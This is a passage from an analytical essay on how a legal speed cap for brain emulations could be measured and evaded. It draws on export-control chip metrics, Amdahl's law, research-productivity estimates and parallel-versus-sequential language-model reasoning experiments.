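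In a program that updates everything at every step, the simulated time elapsed is the number of steps multiplied by their length. This calculation doesn't work for newer, event-driven software. If 300 simulated milliseconds pass between two spikes at a synapse, a step-based program updates the synapse 3,000 times and an event-driven one updates it once. But that single update still requires the 300 milliseconds as an input, because the program has to calculate how far the synapse's state has decayed. Every spike therefore carries a time stamp in simulated time, and an inspector can compare these stamps with real time instead of counting steps.

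The stamps are still only numbers in a program. An operator could divide every duration in the model by ten, including the time steps, so that a neuron's 20-millisecond reaction time becomes 2 milliseconds. The brain would go through the same states in the same order, but the log would show a tenth of the simulated time, so an emulation running at 100× would appear to run at 10×.

The inspector therefore needs something biological to check the stamps against. One possibility is the alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second in a living person. In an emulation running at 10×, it should repeat about 80 to 120 times per calendar second, regardless of what the log records. The reaction times of neurons in the original scan would provide another check.

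Distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, is a harder case. It could greatly reduce the computing needed. In 2020, Joe Carlsmith's central estimate was that matching the brain's cognitive work takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1/300 of the event-driven figure. Nobody knows whether a distilled network would keep behaving like the person for more than a few seconds.

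The possible reference clock depends on the network's training data. If engineers trained it on the activity of brain regions, each of its steps might stand for, for example, 10 milliseconds of the original's simulated time, and the inspector could go on counting. If they trained it only on what the person said and did, nothing inside it needs to correspond to a moment of brain activity. The law might not even cover this second network, because it is only a simulation by the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues use, and a cap on emulations could adopt that definition.

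The remaining option for such a network is to time it against the person. If she needed three hours to write a memo and the network needs one minute, its speed ratio on memos is 180×. The ratio might be in the millions for arithmetic and 1× for conversation, where the other speaker sets the pace. A regulator would have to choose a basket of tasks, as a statistical office chooses a basket of goods to measure inflation. Operators would then have a reason to slow the network down specifically on those tasks.

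Even with a reliable clock, edits to the emulated brain can change how much waking time a given speed ratio allows. A person who sleeps eight hours a night has 16 waking hours in each simulated day. An edit that removed her need for sleep would give her 24, or 50% more, at the same speed ratio. The edit would have to do more than keep her awake, since losing sleep badly impairs memory. A rule could instead limit waking hours per calendar day. An ordinary sleeper running at 10× gets 160, so the sleepless version would be limited to about 6.7×.

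Faster learning would be less visible. The lasting changes in synapses that store memories develop over minutes and hours, so a program can calculate them separately from the firing of neurons, and less often. If somebody tripled the rate of those changes and left the firing at 10×, the emulated person might learn a language in a third of the simulated time while her neurons still fired within the limit, though nobody knows whether this would work. A regulator would then have to compare the edited version with the unedited scan as both took the same course, and on that basis the edited one should run at only 3.3×. But people differ in how quickly they learn without any editing, and few legislatures would want to slow down somebody who is naturally a fast learner. It may be simpler to require approval for edits than to build them into the speed ratio.

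### Whether the time is felt

All of this measures simulated time. Subjective time may seem to be what really matters, since years that nobody experiences would hardly count as years. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how long an emulated criminal should spend in prison if the sentence is four years. For someone running at 1,000×, four calendar years would mean four thousand years of experience, while four years of experience would take a day and a half. They state, without arguing for it, a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that where the length of an experience matters morally in itself, its subjective length is what counts.

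Bostrom and Yudkowsky also distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of time. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer, but the brain's basic computations probably run at about the same speed, so little extra subjective time passes. An emulation's subjective time is therefore closely tied to its simulated time, and an inspector would learn little by asking the emulated person how long the day had felt.

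Whether this kind of duration matters morally is disputed. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen looks for an account of felt time on which a pain is worse because it feels longer, and does not find one. According to one theory, time seems to slow down, as people report it does in car accidents, when their thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts move faster.

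Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make a longer experience. He finds only one plausible way for the number of frames to matter in general. People might be briefly unconscious between frames, and a faster rate would shorten those gaps. The extra harm would then be extra clock time spent in pain. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing the gaps can multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. For a million-fold speed-up to make pain a million times worse, ordinary people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives.

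Many people find a thought experiment more convincing than any theory. Probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life, and after her death computers replay it, some in under an hour and others over decades. Each replay feels the same from the inside, so it seems that each must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Mogensen replies that the replays are indistinguishable only if one matches their moments by subjective time, which assumes the answer. If any matching will do, then a steady one-second pain matches a steady two-second pain moment for moment, and the longer pain is surely worse.

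He also rejects an argument from computation. Every replay performs the same computation, and in the standard abstract model, the Turing machine, the steps of a computation have no duration. Mogensen regards this as a gap in the model, since experience plainly takes time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) treats the same gap as a challenge to the view that consciousness is computation. It quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks whether an experience would stretch over the pause if a computer stopped halfway through it for 1,000 years, or whether the subject would feel nothing in between. One answer it discusses is to make correct timing part of the computation, which would add to the computational view without abandoning it.

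A reader responding to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the argument from computation can be made without Turing machines. The reader imagines two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. This version avoids the abstract model, but someone who already believes that clock time matters can still say that the fast brain suffers half as much.

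Another reply is that slowing a processor's clock doesn't slow the signals inside it and only lengthens the waits between them. If those waits are like spells of unconsciousness, the slow run contains no more experience than the fast one. That seems right for speed that comes from the clock, but an operator who speeds up an emulation by adding chips changes much more than the waits.

A regulator can leave the question open. The finance official gets ahead of her committee because she has done seventy days of thinking since the last meeting, and she would be just as far ahead if those days had felt like an afternoon, or like nothing at all. A judge passing sentence needs the moral measure, and so does anyone weighing what a speed cap takes from the people under it. Shulman and Bostrom's point that a mind at 1,000× lives a thousand years in one calendar year makes a cap look like a very large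 loss. If Mogensen is right, the pleasures of that calendar year add up to only one year's worth, and slowing the mind to 10× loses none of them. The mind would still read fewer books and finish less work, which many people would count as a loss in itself.

### Counting decisions

A law could also limit only a machine's output, for instance to twenty decisions a day. This has the advantage of measuring something that affects other people, and it would work the same way for an emulation, a distilled network, or an AI system that copies no brain.

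But one decision can cover many actions. The finance official could put ten thousand payments into one budget and sign it once, or decide once to install software that approves payments by itself. A limit on decisions also doesn't restrict her thinking time. At 1,000×, she would have almost three years to prepare each day's twenty decisions. That is harmless if they concern potholes, but it gives her a great advantage if they are offers in a negotiation with someone who has had one night to think. Twenty copies of her could also make four hundred decisions a day between them unless they shared an allowance. Counting decisions is useful for slowing down particular actions, but it is a poor measure of how fast anyone is thinking.

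### How export controls measured computers

Nobody has yet tried to regulate the speed of a mind, but the United States has restricted exports of fast computers for 35 years and has repeatedly had to redefine "fast".

From 1991 to 2006, US export controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance, an estimate of how many millions of operations a computer could theoretically perform per second. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, explains that a rating had to be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number. The formula gradually stopped meeting most of these requirements. As chips grew more complicated, the calculation sometimes needed a manufacturer's private design details, and even then experts disagreed about the answer.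 The formula also overrated machines built from ordinary processors compared with purpose-built supercomputers.

Meanwhile, ordinary processors were becoming widely available, and buyers could link them together. By the late 1990s, China had built several high-performance computers from American microprocessors, and the latest may have reached 10,000 million operations per second. Exporters were then selling China growing numbers of complete machines rated between 2,000 and 7,000 million. Limiting the rating of each machine sold did little to stop customers from buying parts and building faster machines themselves.

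Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart examined these controls in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). A later CISAC study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, lists three conditions that such controls need in order to work. Some important problems must be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without high-performance computing. A country of concern must be able to pursue those problems. The machines must also have features that make control possible.

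The same conditions apply quite well to a speed cap. A hall-sized machine with 20,000 chips has features that someone can control, but a distilled network that fits on a few chips may have none. The first condition is less certain to hold, because it fails if many slow copies can do whatever one fast mind can.

Adjusted peak performance replaced the old formula in 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, and weights each processor by type:

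$$\text{APP} = W_1R_1 + W_2R_2 + \dots + W_nR_n$$

Here R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The sum leaves out processors in other servers if only an ordinary network connects them. In an example, the Bureau of Industry and Security rates a cluster of four-processor servers joined by Ethernet at 0.00624, however many servers it has. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed gets 6.39, because a specially designed network connects them. A cluster of 1,024 of those servers would have the same number of processors and the same peak arithmetic, but a rating about a thousand times lower.

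This made some sense, because the formula was meant to pick out machines that excel at working on a single problem, such as running an emulation, and processors on a slow network spend much of their time waiting when they do such work. But the guide sorted networks by name and put InfiniBand, which now connects many AI clusters, on the exempt list with Ethernet. On that reading, a brain emulated on 20,000 chips connected by InfiniBand would count as one server. If those chips handled only 32-bit numbers, which might be enough for simulating neurons, its rating would be zero.

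The October 2022 rule on AI chips dealt with both weaknesses. It multiplied a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved, so that low-precision arithmetic counted, and it replaced the list of networks with a threshold for data transfer speed. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on the first measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100, soon followed.

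Of these rules, the 600-gigabyte threshold came closest to limiting speed rather than quantity, because it concerned how well chips could work together on one task. It still would not have matched emulation closely. The main problem at high speed ratios is the delay of about a microsecond before any message arrives, and the rule measured how much data a chip could send rather than this delay.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect threshold and made total processing performance the main measure. This was again operations multiplied by number length, and the limit stayed at 4,800. The rule also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to prevent customers from getting around the limit by buying more small chips. A chip with a total processing performance of only 1,600 needed a licence if its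 performance density reached 5.92. A lower tier covered some chips below these limits.

These measures covered chips that the drafters may not have had in mind. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors, which are general-purpose chips, seemed to fall into the lower tier, and that three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence. CSET could not calculate the density for some other chips because it could not find their areas.

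They also missed the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier began for chips of its density. It did arithmetic much more slowly than the H100, but it had 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and could move about four terabytes per second instead of three. That combination suits an AI model answering questions. It would also suit an emulation, whose size depends on memory and whose speed may depend on memory traffic. The brain that fills 20,000 H100s would fit on about 16,700 H20s.

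*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, warned about a pending shipment of more than 1.3 million of these chips to Chinese technology companies. By the same arithmetic, that is enough to hold 78 emulated people. The institute also pointed out that a separate rule restricts the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. It argued that Tencent had very likely breached this rule by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model, even though each chip was legal to sell. The assembled machine is also what matters for an emulation, but the exporter sees only the chips.

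Export rules have since added memory bandwidth as a measure. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a range that includes Nvidia's H200. Older measures persist, and in April 2026 AMD (2026) was still publishing adjusted peak performance for every generation of its EPYC server processors. Export controls in 2026 therefore use different measures for general computers, AI chips and supercomputers, and regulators have changed the ones for chips every few years.

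Chip designers evaded the rule by cutting only the measured capabilities that their customers could spare. The operator of an emulation under a 10× speed cap would do the same, holding the firing of neurons at 9.9× while improving memory, sleep and learning. The Bureau of Industry and Security rates a computer with several modes by the fastest of them. A speed metric for emulations could usefully do the same, by taking the speed ratio of whichever process runs furthest ahead of biology.

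The speed ratio also fails one of the bureau's tests, because it depends entirely on software. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a standard brain model and rating each large machine by the highest speed at which it can run that model. The rating would not depend on what the owner was running, and it would take account of the network, which the 2006 formula mostly left out. But it would require running a benchmark, whereas the export formulas needed only data sheets, and a better program could suddenly make it obsolete. Many machines that never run emulations would also get high ratings. Inspectors could use the ratings to decide which buildings to visit, but once there they would still need the time stamps and something biological to check them against.

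## Can many copies at human speed replace one fast mind?

A 10× speed cap forbids one emulation running at 100× but allows a thousand running at 10×. If the thousand could finish the same work as quickly, the cap would achieve very little. Whether they could depends mostly on how much of the work must be done in a fixed order.

### The longest chain of steps

In any large task, some steps can't start until others have finished. How quickly a group can finish the task depends largely on two numbers. The total work, W, is how long one person at human speed would need to do every step. The critical path, C, is how long the same person would need for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Extra workers can't shorten C, although they can divide W among themselves.

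Adding up a million numbers has a very short critical path. As Sandberg explains, many processors can add the numbers in pairs simultaneously, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about 20 rounds instead of the million steps a single processor needs. Calculating the orbits of three bodies that pull on one another has a long critical path because every position depends on the previous one, so extra processors provide almost no speedup.

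If N copies of an emulation all run at speed ratio r, the time T that they need for a task satisfies

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{W}{N r},\ \frac{C}{r}\right).$$

The first term is the time the copies would take if they could divide the work perfectly, and it depends only on the number of copies times their speed. The second is the time the chain takes at speed r, however many copies there are.

Suppose writing a new tax code takes 30 years of work. Three years of that work must be done in order, because nobody can set the rates before settling the definitions, or write the exemptions before setting the rates.

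| Copies and speed | Work divided perfectly (years) | Chain alone (years) | Least possible time (years) | Time by Amdahl's law (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 10× | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 at 1× | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 at 1× | 0.03 | 3 | 3 | 3.03 |
| 10 at 10× | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

Ten copies at human speed could, at best, match one mind at 10×. Adding another 990 copies would not finish the job in less than three years, but running the original ten at 10× could finish it in under four months.

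The last column uses a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, states it this way: if a fraction f of the work can go S times faster, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{1-f+f/S}$$

times faster. Making 40 per cent of a job 90 times faster therefore makes the whole job only about 1.65 times faster. In the tax code, 27 of the 30 years are divisible, so f is 0.9. Ten copies finish 5.3 times sooner than one, and no number of copies can do better than ten times sooner.

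Amdahl's law assumes that the other copies wait while one of them works through the chain. If they can work on separate chapters in the meantime, the time falls towards the three-year minimum. The actual time lies between the last two columns, as long as handing work over takes no time and no copy sits idle while a step is ready to start.

The same law also limits the gains from speed. If the tax code needs six months of public consultation after the drafting, ten copies at 10× need at least 0.8 years. Running them at 100× only reduces that minimum to 0.53 years.

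A 10× cap therefore guarantees that a task will take at least C/10, however many copies work on it. This gives limited protection, because the cap alone would give everyone else a year's notice only if the task required ten years of human-speed thought that had to be done in sequence, and few political projects obviously require that.

Operators would also look for ways to shorten the chain. C depends on the method used to do the task, and a different method may have a much smaller C. Sandberg warns against underestimating what programmers gain by reorganising a problem or settling for an approximate answer. Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* gives the example of linear programming, a common way of planning production and transport. Theorists suspect that no exact method divides well among many processors, but fast approximate methods usually give good enough answers.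 The drafters of the tax code might likewise finish years sooner, with a slightly worse code, if they agreed on rough definitions in the first month, wrote all the chapters at the same time, and fixed the contradictions at the end.

### The parallel penalty

Nobody has measured the critical path of a research programme or a political campaign. Economists have instead tried to estimate how much faster technology advances when more people work on it. The usual equation, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give it, is

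$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}.$$

A is the level of technology, I is the research effort (for example, the number of researchers), and θ is a constant. β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ describes how much extra researchers help at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because a value below 1 means people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

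The equation has no term for thinking speed, since every researcher so far has run at 1×. But adding one is straightforward. If a whole research group runs r times faster, including its meetings and its computers, it makes a year's progress in 1/r years. Its effective research effort is then

$$r \times N^{\lambda},$$

and one mind at speed r is worth r^(1/λ) copies at human speed. With λ at 0.5, a hundred copies equal one mind at 10×.

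If the hardware a mind needs is proportional to its speed, the hundred copies need about ten times as much hardware as the fast mind. An operator who wanted a 100× researcher under a 10× cap could use a hundred copies at 10×, which would again take ten times the hardware. For a rich government, the cap would then mainly make the work more expensive rather than prevent it.

Published values of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some signs that journals had favoured certain results. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reports that Erdil and colleagues found about 0.4 for human work on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, an assumption taken from the economist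 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of copies needed to replace a fast mind depends heavily on which value is used.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Copies at 1× that equal one mind at 10× | Copies at 1× that equal one mind at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | average in Sequeira and Neves | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.4 | Stockfish, as reported in *GATE* | about 320 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | round number used above | 100 | 10,000 |
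| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | about 22 | about 460 |
| 1 | no penalty | 10 | 100 |

The lowest figure is probably too low for copies. Many studies measure research effort in money, and doubling a budget doesn't double the number of researchers. *GATE* allows for this by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35, which gives 0.14 for the return on money. Sequeira and Neves also found higher values in studies that measured effort in labour, which is closer to adding copies.

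Statistics may not be able to settle the question. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to American productivity from 1948 to 2014, their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. That is compatible with a heavy penalty, no penalty, or even no effect of researchers on productivity. The estimate is so imprecise because productivity and the number of researchers rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. For separating λ from β, the 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations.

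Using any of these values to compare a crowd with a single mind is also a large extrapolation. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers are equivalent to a hundred researchers at 2.5×, which seems reasonable. But the same formula makes them equivalent to one researcher at 16×. That is hard to believe of a laboratory full of chemists, engineers and statisticians, since no one of them has all the others' skills, but easier to believe of a thousand copies of one chemist.

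At the other extreme, the formula implies that enough copies can match any speed. With λ at 0.5, a million copies at human speed would equal one mind at 1,000× and finish the tax code in 11 days, even though the critical path alone takes three years at human speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the same objection to the standard growth models. He argues that however many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

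Trammell proposes that research effort counts only up to a ceiling set by "parallelization technology", the tools that let people divide work and recombine it. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once. On this view, λ is a fair guide to the value of a few extra copies, but the critical path matters more when the number of copies is very large. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, similarly suspects that each agent's speed may eventually limit what more agents can add, and notes that running them faster would remove that limit.

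### Teams of people

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. Ten people form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form nearly half a million.

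Later tests on open-source software gave conflicting results. Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giuseppe Ghezzi reported in 2014 that output grew faster than the number of active developers, typically as about the 4/3 power of that number. Two years later, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer examined 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and over 580,000 recorded changes, and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. They linked the fall to the growth rate of the network of developers editing one another's files. The second result fits Brooks's explanation better, but neither study assigned developers to teams at random. A project in a busy period attracts contributors, so high output may also make the team larger.

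Copies of one emulated person would avoid some of these problems. A new copy needs no training, because she knows everything the original knew at the time of copying. Trammell expects a large one-time gain of this kind for AIs that do research, which can start with the same knowledge and read one another's logs without years of education. The hundredth copy is also as able as the first, whereas a growing laboratory may have to hire weaker candidates. Copies would probably also trust one another, at least at first.

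A group of copies has as many pairs as any other group of the same size, however, and the copies' shared knowledge soon gets out of date. After a hundred copies have worked separately for a week, each remembers a different week. Each can still guess how the others think, but has to ask them or read their notes to learn what they found out.

Copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the simplest statistical model, if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average opinion of N judges is worth as much as that of

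$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and a million copies are hardly better.

A fast mind has the same blind spots as her copies, so this doesn't by itself favour her. But shared blind spots may make λ lower for copies than for human teams, whose members catch mistakes that the others would all have made. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the savings in training and trust, and the answer probably depends on the job. Copies should do well at work that one competent person could do alone given enough time, and badly at work that needs somebody to disagree.

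### Chess

In chess, thinking time is easy to measure and a computer can evaluate the moves. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The same players made substantially more blunders, and worse ones, in rapid games. An emulated grandmaster running at 10× on an ordinary chess clock would have ten times as long to think about each move, so she should gain something like the benefit of moving from rapid to slow chess.

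Copies could get some of that benefit by each studying a different candidate move. But when looking ten moves ahead along one line, each step depends on the one before it, and the copies would also have to compare their findings before time ran out.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, with a day for each move. His opponents chose their moves by vote. They had young experts to advise them, computers to check their ideas, and an online forum where analysts could divide up the possible lines of play. Kasparov won in 62 moves after four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

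A crowd of mostly far weaker players gave the world champion a very hard game, which suggests that people can divide chess analysis fairly well when they have a day to combine their work. But this was only one game, and it didn't test speed because both sides had the same time limit. The world team also differed from a team of copies in nearly every way. Fifty thousand copies of Kasparov would not have cast ignorant votes, but they would have tended to overlook the same replies.

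### Language models

Language models offer the closest existing comparison, because researchers can run the same model many times. A model writes out its reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on those before it. An experimenter can use 16,000 tokens for one long chain of reasoning, or for eight separate chains of 2,000 tokens each and then take the most common answer. If both arrangements must finish in the same calendar time, this compares one mind at 8× speed with eight copies at 1×.

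On some problems, one long chain of reasoning does far better than many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that the long chain has an exponential advantage in working out which points are connected in certain networks, and confirms the pattern in experiments with both specially trained and general models. Similarly, a person who has to stop halfway through tracing a route in a maze can only guess where it leads, and a vote among many such people only combines their guesses.

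*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found something similar when models carried out a long series of simple steps. A version of Gemma 3 that did not reason in writing answered many times at each turn, using about as many tokens as a version that did. Voting among these answers improved the results only slightly, much less than reasoning did. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), a Qwen3 model answered difficult science questions with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Repeatedly revising one answer beat voting among separate answers at every budget, by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points.

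Other experiments favour the copies. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave a model 16,000 tokens and found that running parallel chains was about 22 per cent more accurate than telling it to wait and think more, and 47 per cent more accurate than making it think for an exact length. *ParaThinker* (2025) offers an explanation, which it calls "Tunnel Vision". A model's first few tokens can commit it to a poor approach for the rest of its budget. Separate chains start in different ways, so at least one is more likely to start well.

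The results conflict less than they seem to. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself notes that voting among parallel answers is highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning, where a short attempt often succeeds. Voting fails when each step depends on the result of the previous one, because no short attempt gets far enough. How the model uses the extra time also matters. *The Sequential Edge* had the model revise its work, whereas *Does Thinking More always Help?* kept the model thinking after it would normally have stopped, which can make answers worse.

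An emulated person at 10× could avoid some of that by stopping when she had finished. She could also imitate a team by making ten attempts one after another, while ten slow copies could not imitate a single long line of thought. But she would remember her earlier attempts, so she might find it hard to approach the problem afresh. A copy who had never seen those attempts would not have this difficulty.

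The parallel chains in these experiments resemble new copies of a person because they all have the same knowledge and blind spots. But the experiments differ greatly from a ministry of emulations. The chains generally don't talk to one another before voting, most of the questions have a single correct answer, and all the thinking is over within minutes. Trammell suggests a better test, in which growing numbers of AI agents would work together for a fixed time on a problem such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would show when extra agents stop helping, which he says researchers have barely studied.

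### Which political work depends on speed

The emulated finance official and her committee are an example of how this applies to politics. The figures below are invented but are enough to sort the work.

Monitoring can be done almost entirely in parallel. If a city wants to check 10,000 contracts and each takes a day at human speed, that is about 27 years of work, but no check depends on another. Ten thousand copies at 1× could therefore finish in a day, while one mind at 100× would need over three months. A speed cap would barely slow surveillance of a population either, since a separate copy can watch each person.

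This also helps the committee. An official running at 10× human speed produces ten days of records every calendar day, and ten auditors at human speed can read them all. But each auditor sees only a tenth of the records, so they have to confer to notice a scheme that runs through the whole set. They also lag behind her, as the committee does.

Persuading many people is just as easy to divide among copies. Talking to each of a million voters for half an hour would take 500,000 hours, which 125,000 copies at human speed could finish in one four-hour evening. Faster emulations couldn't shorten the conversations, because the voters listen at human speed, but they could hold several at once. A 10× cap would therefore only increase the number of copies the campaign needed.

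Copies of an emulated mind can draft most of a long law, such as a tax code, in parallel. Each copy can write a different chapter, but someone has to settle the definitions first and check at the end that the chapters agree. A speed limit would slow those two steps, while whoever had the most copies could still write the chapters fastest.

Negotiation is much more serial, because nobody can answer an offer before knowing what it is. Suppose a deal between cities takes forty rounds, with one simulated day of thought in each. If emulations represent every city, the talks last forty days at 1×, four days at 10× and less than ten hours at 100×. Copies can negotiate separate deals at the same time, but they can shorten a single deal only by preparing answers to offers not yet made. A 10× cap would give the committee four days to notice the talks instead of one working day.

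The speed cap matters less when one side is biological. If a human mayor takes a week over each reply, forty rounds take forty weeks however fast the emulated official runs. Extra speed gives the official only more time to prepare, though that might still be a decisive advantage. Liang (2026) similarly treats human judgement as the serial part of work shared between people and AI. In Liang's model, if a fixed share of the decisions is new to the AI, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, and better AI reduces it only by a constant factor. A rule that people must approve every new kind of decision would therefore slow both a thousand copies and one fast mind.

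Long-term planning probably depends on speed more than any other political work, at least where each idea builds on the last. A faction leader who wants thirty years to plan how to outmanoeuvre her opponents needs three calendar years at 10× and less than four months at 100×. Copies could examine alternative plans, but they could not give her the thirty years of reflection any sooner. Under a 10× cap, her opponents would have time for an election or two before she finished, and without the cap perhaps none. To counter campaigners or informers, whose strength is in their numbers, her opponents would need a limit on copies instead.

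## Do batched, paused and branched runs get around a limit?

The copies and fast minds discussed so far all run steadily at one speed until the work is done. An operator can also run many emulations together on the same computer, stop them for months, or run one person's day a thousand times and keep only the version that went best.

### One busy machine, many possible speeds

Companies that sell access to language models already choose between serving one user quickly and serving many users cheaply. Latency is how long a user waits for each token, and throughput is the number of tokens per second that all users receive together. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory. With batching, the chip can read them once and produce the next token for each of hundreds of users.

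Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with a single chip running a model with N parameters of p bytes each. If the chip reads m bytes per second, performs C operations per second and serves b requests together, the time per token is

$$\text{latency}=\max\left(\frac{pN}{m},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right).$$

The time to read the model from memory, pN/m, is the same for any number of requests, while the arithmetic time grows with the batch. On an H100 the two are equal at a batch of about 300. This figure assumes the arithmetic runs on the chip's matrix units, which suit language models far better than neuron equations. A model with eight billion two-byte parameters takes about 5 milliseconds to read, so a single user gets about 200 tokens per second. Three hundred users would also get about 200 each, for a total of about 60,000 tokens per second.

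Measurements also show that batching saves the most time per token while the batch is still small. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) timed a model's output layer on an A100 chip. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the layer took 203 microseconds per token for one request, 4 for a batch of 64 and 1.4 for a batch of 4,096. *Minions* (2025) estimates that, for most models and hardware, a batch must exceed 100 requests before arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory.

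Making one user's output faster than this takes more chips, and the extra speed is expensive. In Erdil's full model, which includes network delays, an economical way to run Meta's Llama 3 70B is to serve 136 requests at once on seven chips, with each request producing 107 tokens per second. The fastest arrangement uses 24 chips for a single request and produces 189 tokens per second. The user's text arrives 1.8 times faster, but output per chip falls about 260-fold. Using more than 24 chips would slow the request down, because the chips would spend longer exchanging messages.

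Some companies let customers choose how fast a model runs. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same Claude model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, and each response includes a field that reads "fast" or "standard". At its launch in February 2026 it cost six times the normal price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The speed label comes from the company's software, so somebody reading the data centre's electricity meter would not see it.

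An inspector of emulations would have the same difficulty. The data centre described earlier could run a hundred people at 1× or one at 100×. A 10× cap would forbid only the second, but the data centre's utilisation, the share of its capacity in use, would be 100 per cent in both cases.

Processor utilisation can even be lower when an emulation runs faster. In Erdil's single-chip model, a chip that serves one user does arithmetic only about a three-hundredth of the time and waits for memory the rest. An emulation near its machine's top speed would similarly spend much of each step waiting for spikes from other chips, so an inspector who looked for busy processors could miss the fastest emulation at a site.

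### What copies can share

Batching works well for language models because every request uses the same parameters, which do not change during a conversation. Each conversation also needs its own store of intermediate results, called the KV cache. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose parameters occupy 244 gigabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens adds a 36-gigabyte cache. With more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the chips spend longer reading the caches than the shared parameters, and enlarging the batch further helps little.

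Copies of a brain would probably reach that point sooner. People store lasting memories largely by changing the strength of their synapses, so the bulk of the data starts to differ once two copies learn different things. They could keep sharing the list of which neuron connects to which, as long as learning did not rewire it, but each would need her own synaptic strengths and voltages. If a share s of the data stays common, N copies need

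$$s+N(1-s)$$

times the memory of one. With half the data in common, a hundred copies need the memory of 50.5 separate brains. With 99 per cent in common, they need that of about two. Nobody knows what s would be, but it would fall the longer the copies lived apart.

Sharing memory also does not guarantee any saving in reading time. If each synapse receives one spike per simulated second, the chance that an event-driven program needs a given synapse in a given step is 1 in 10,000. Erdil has a formula for language models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and it carries over. If b copies spike independently, the fraction of synapses that at least one of them needs in a step is

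$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^b.$$

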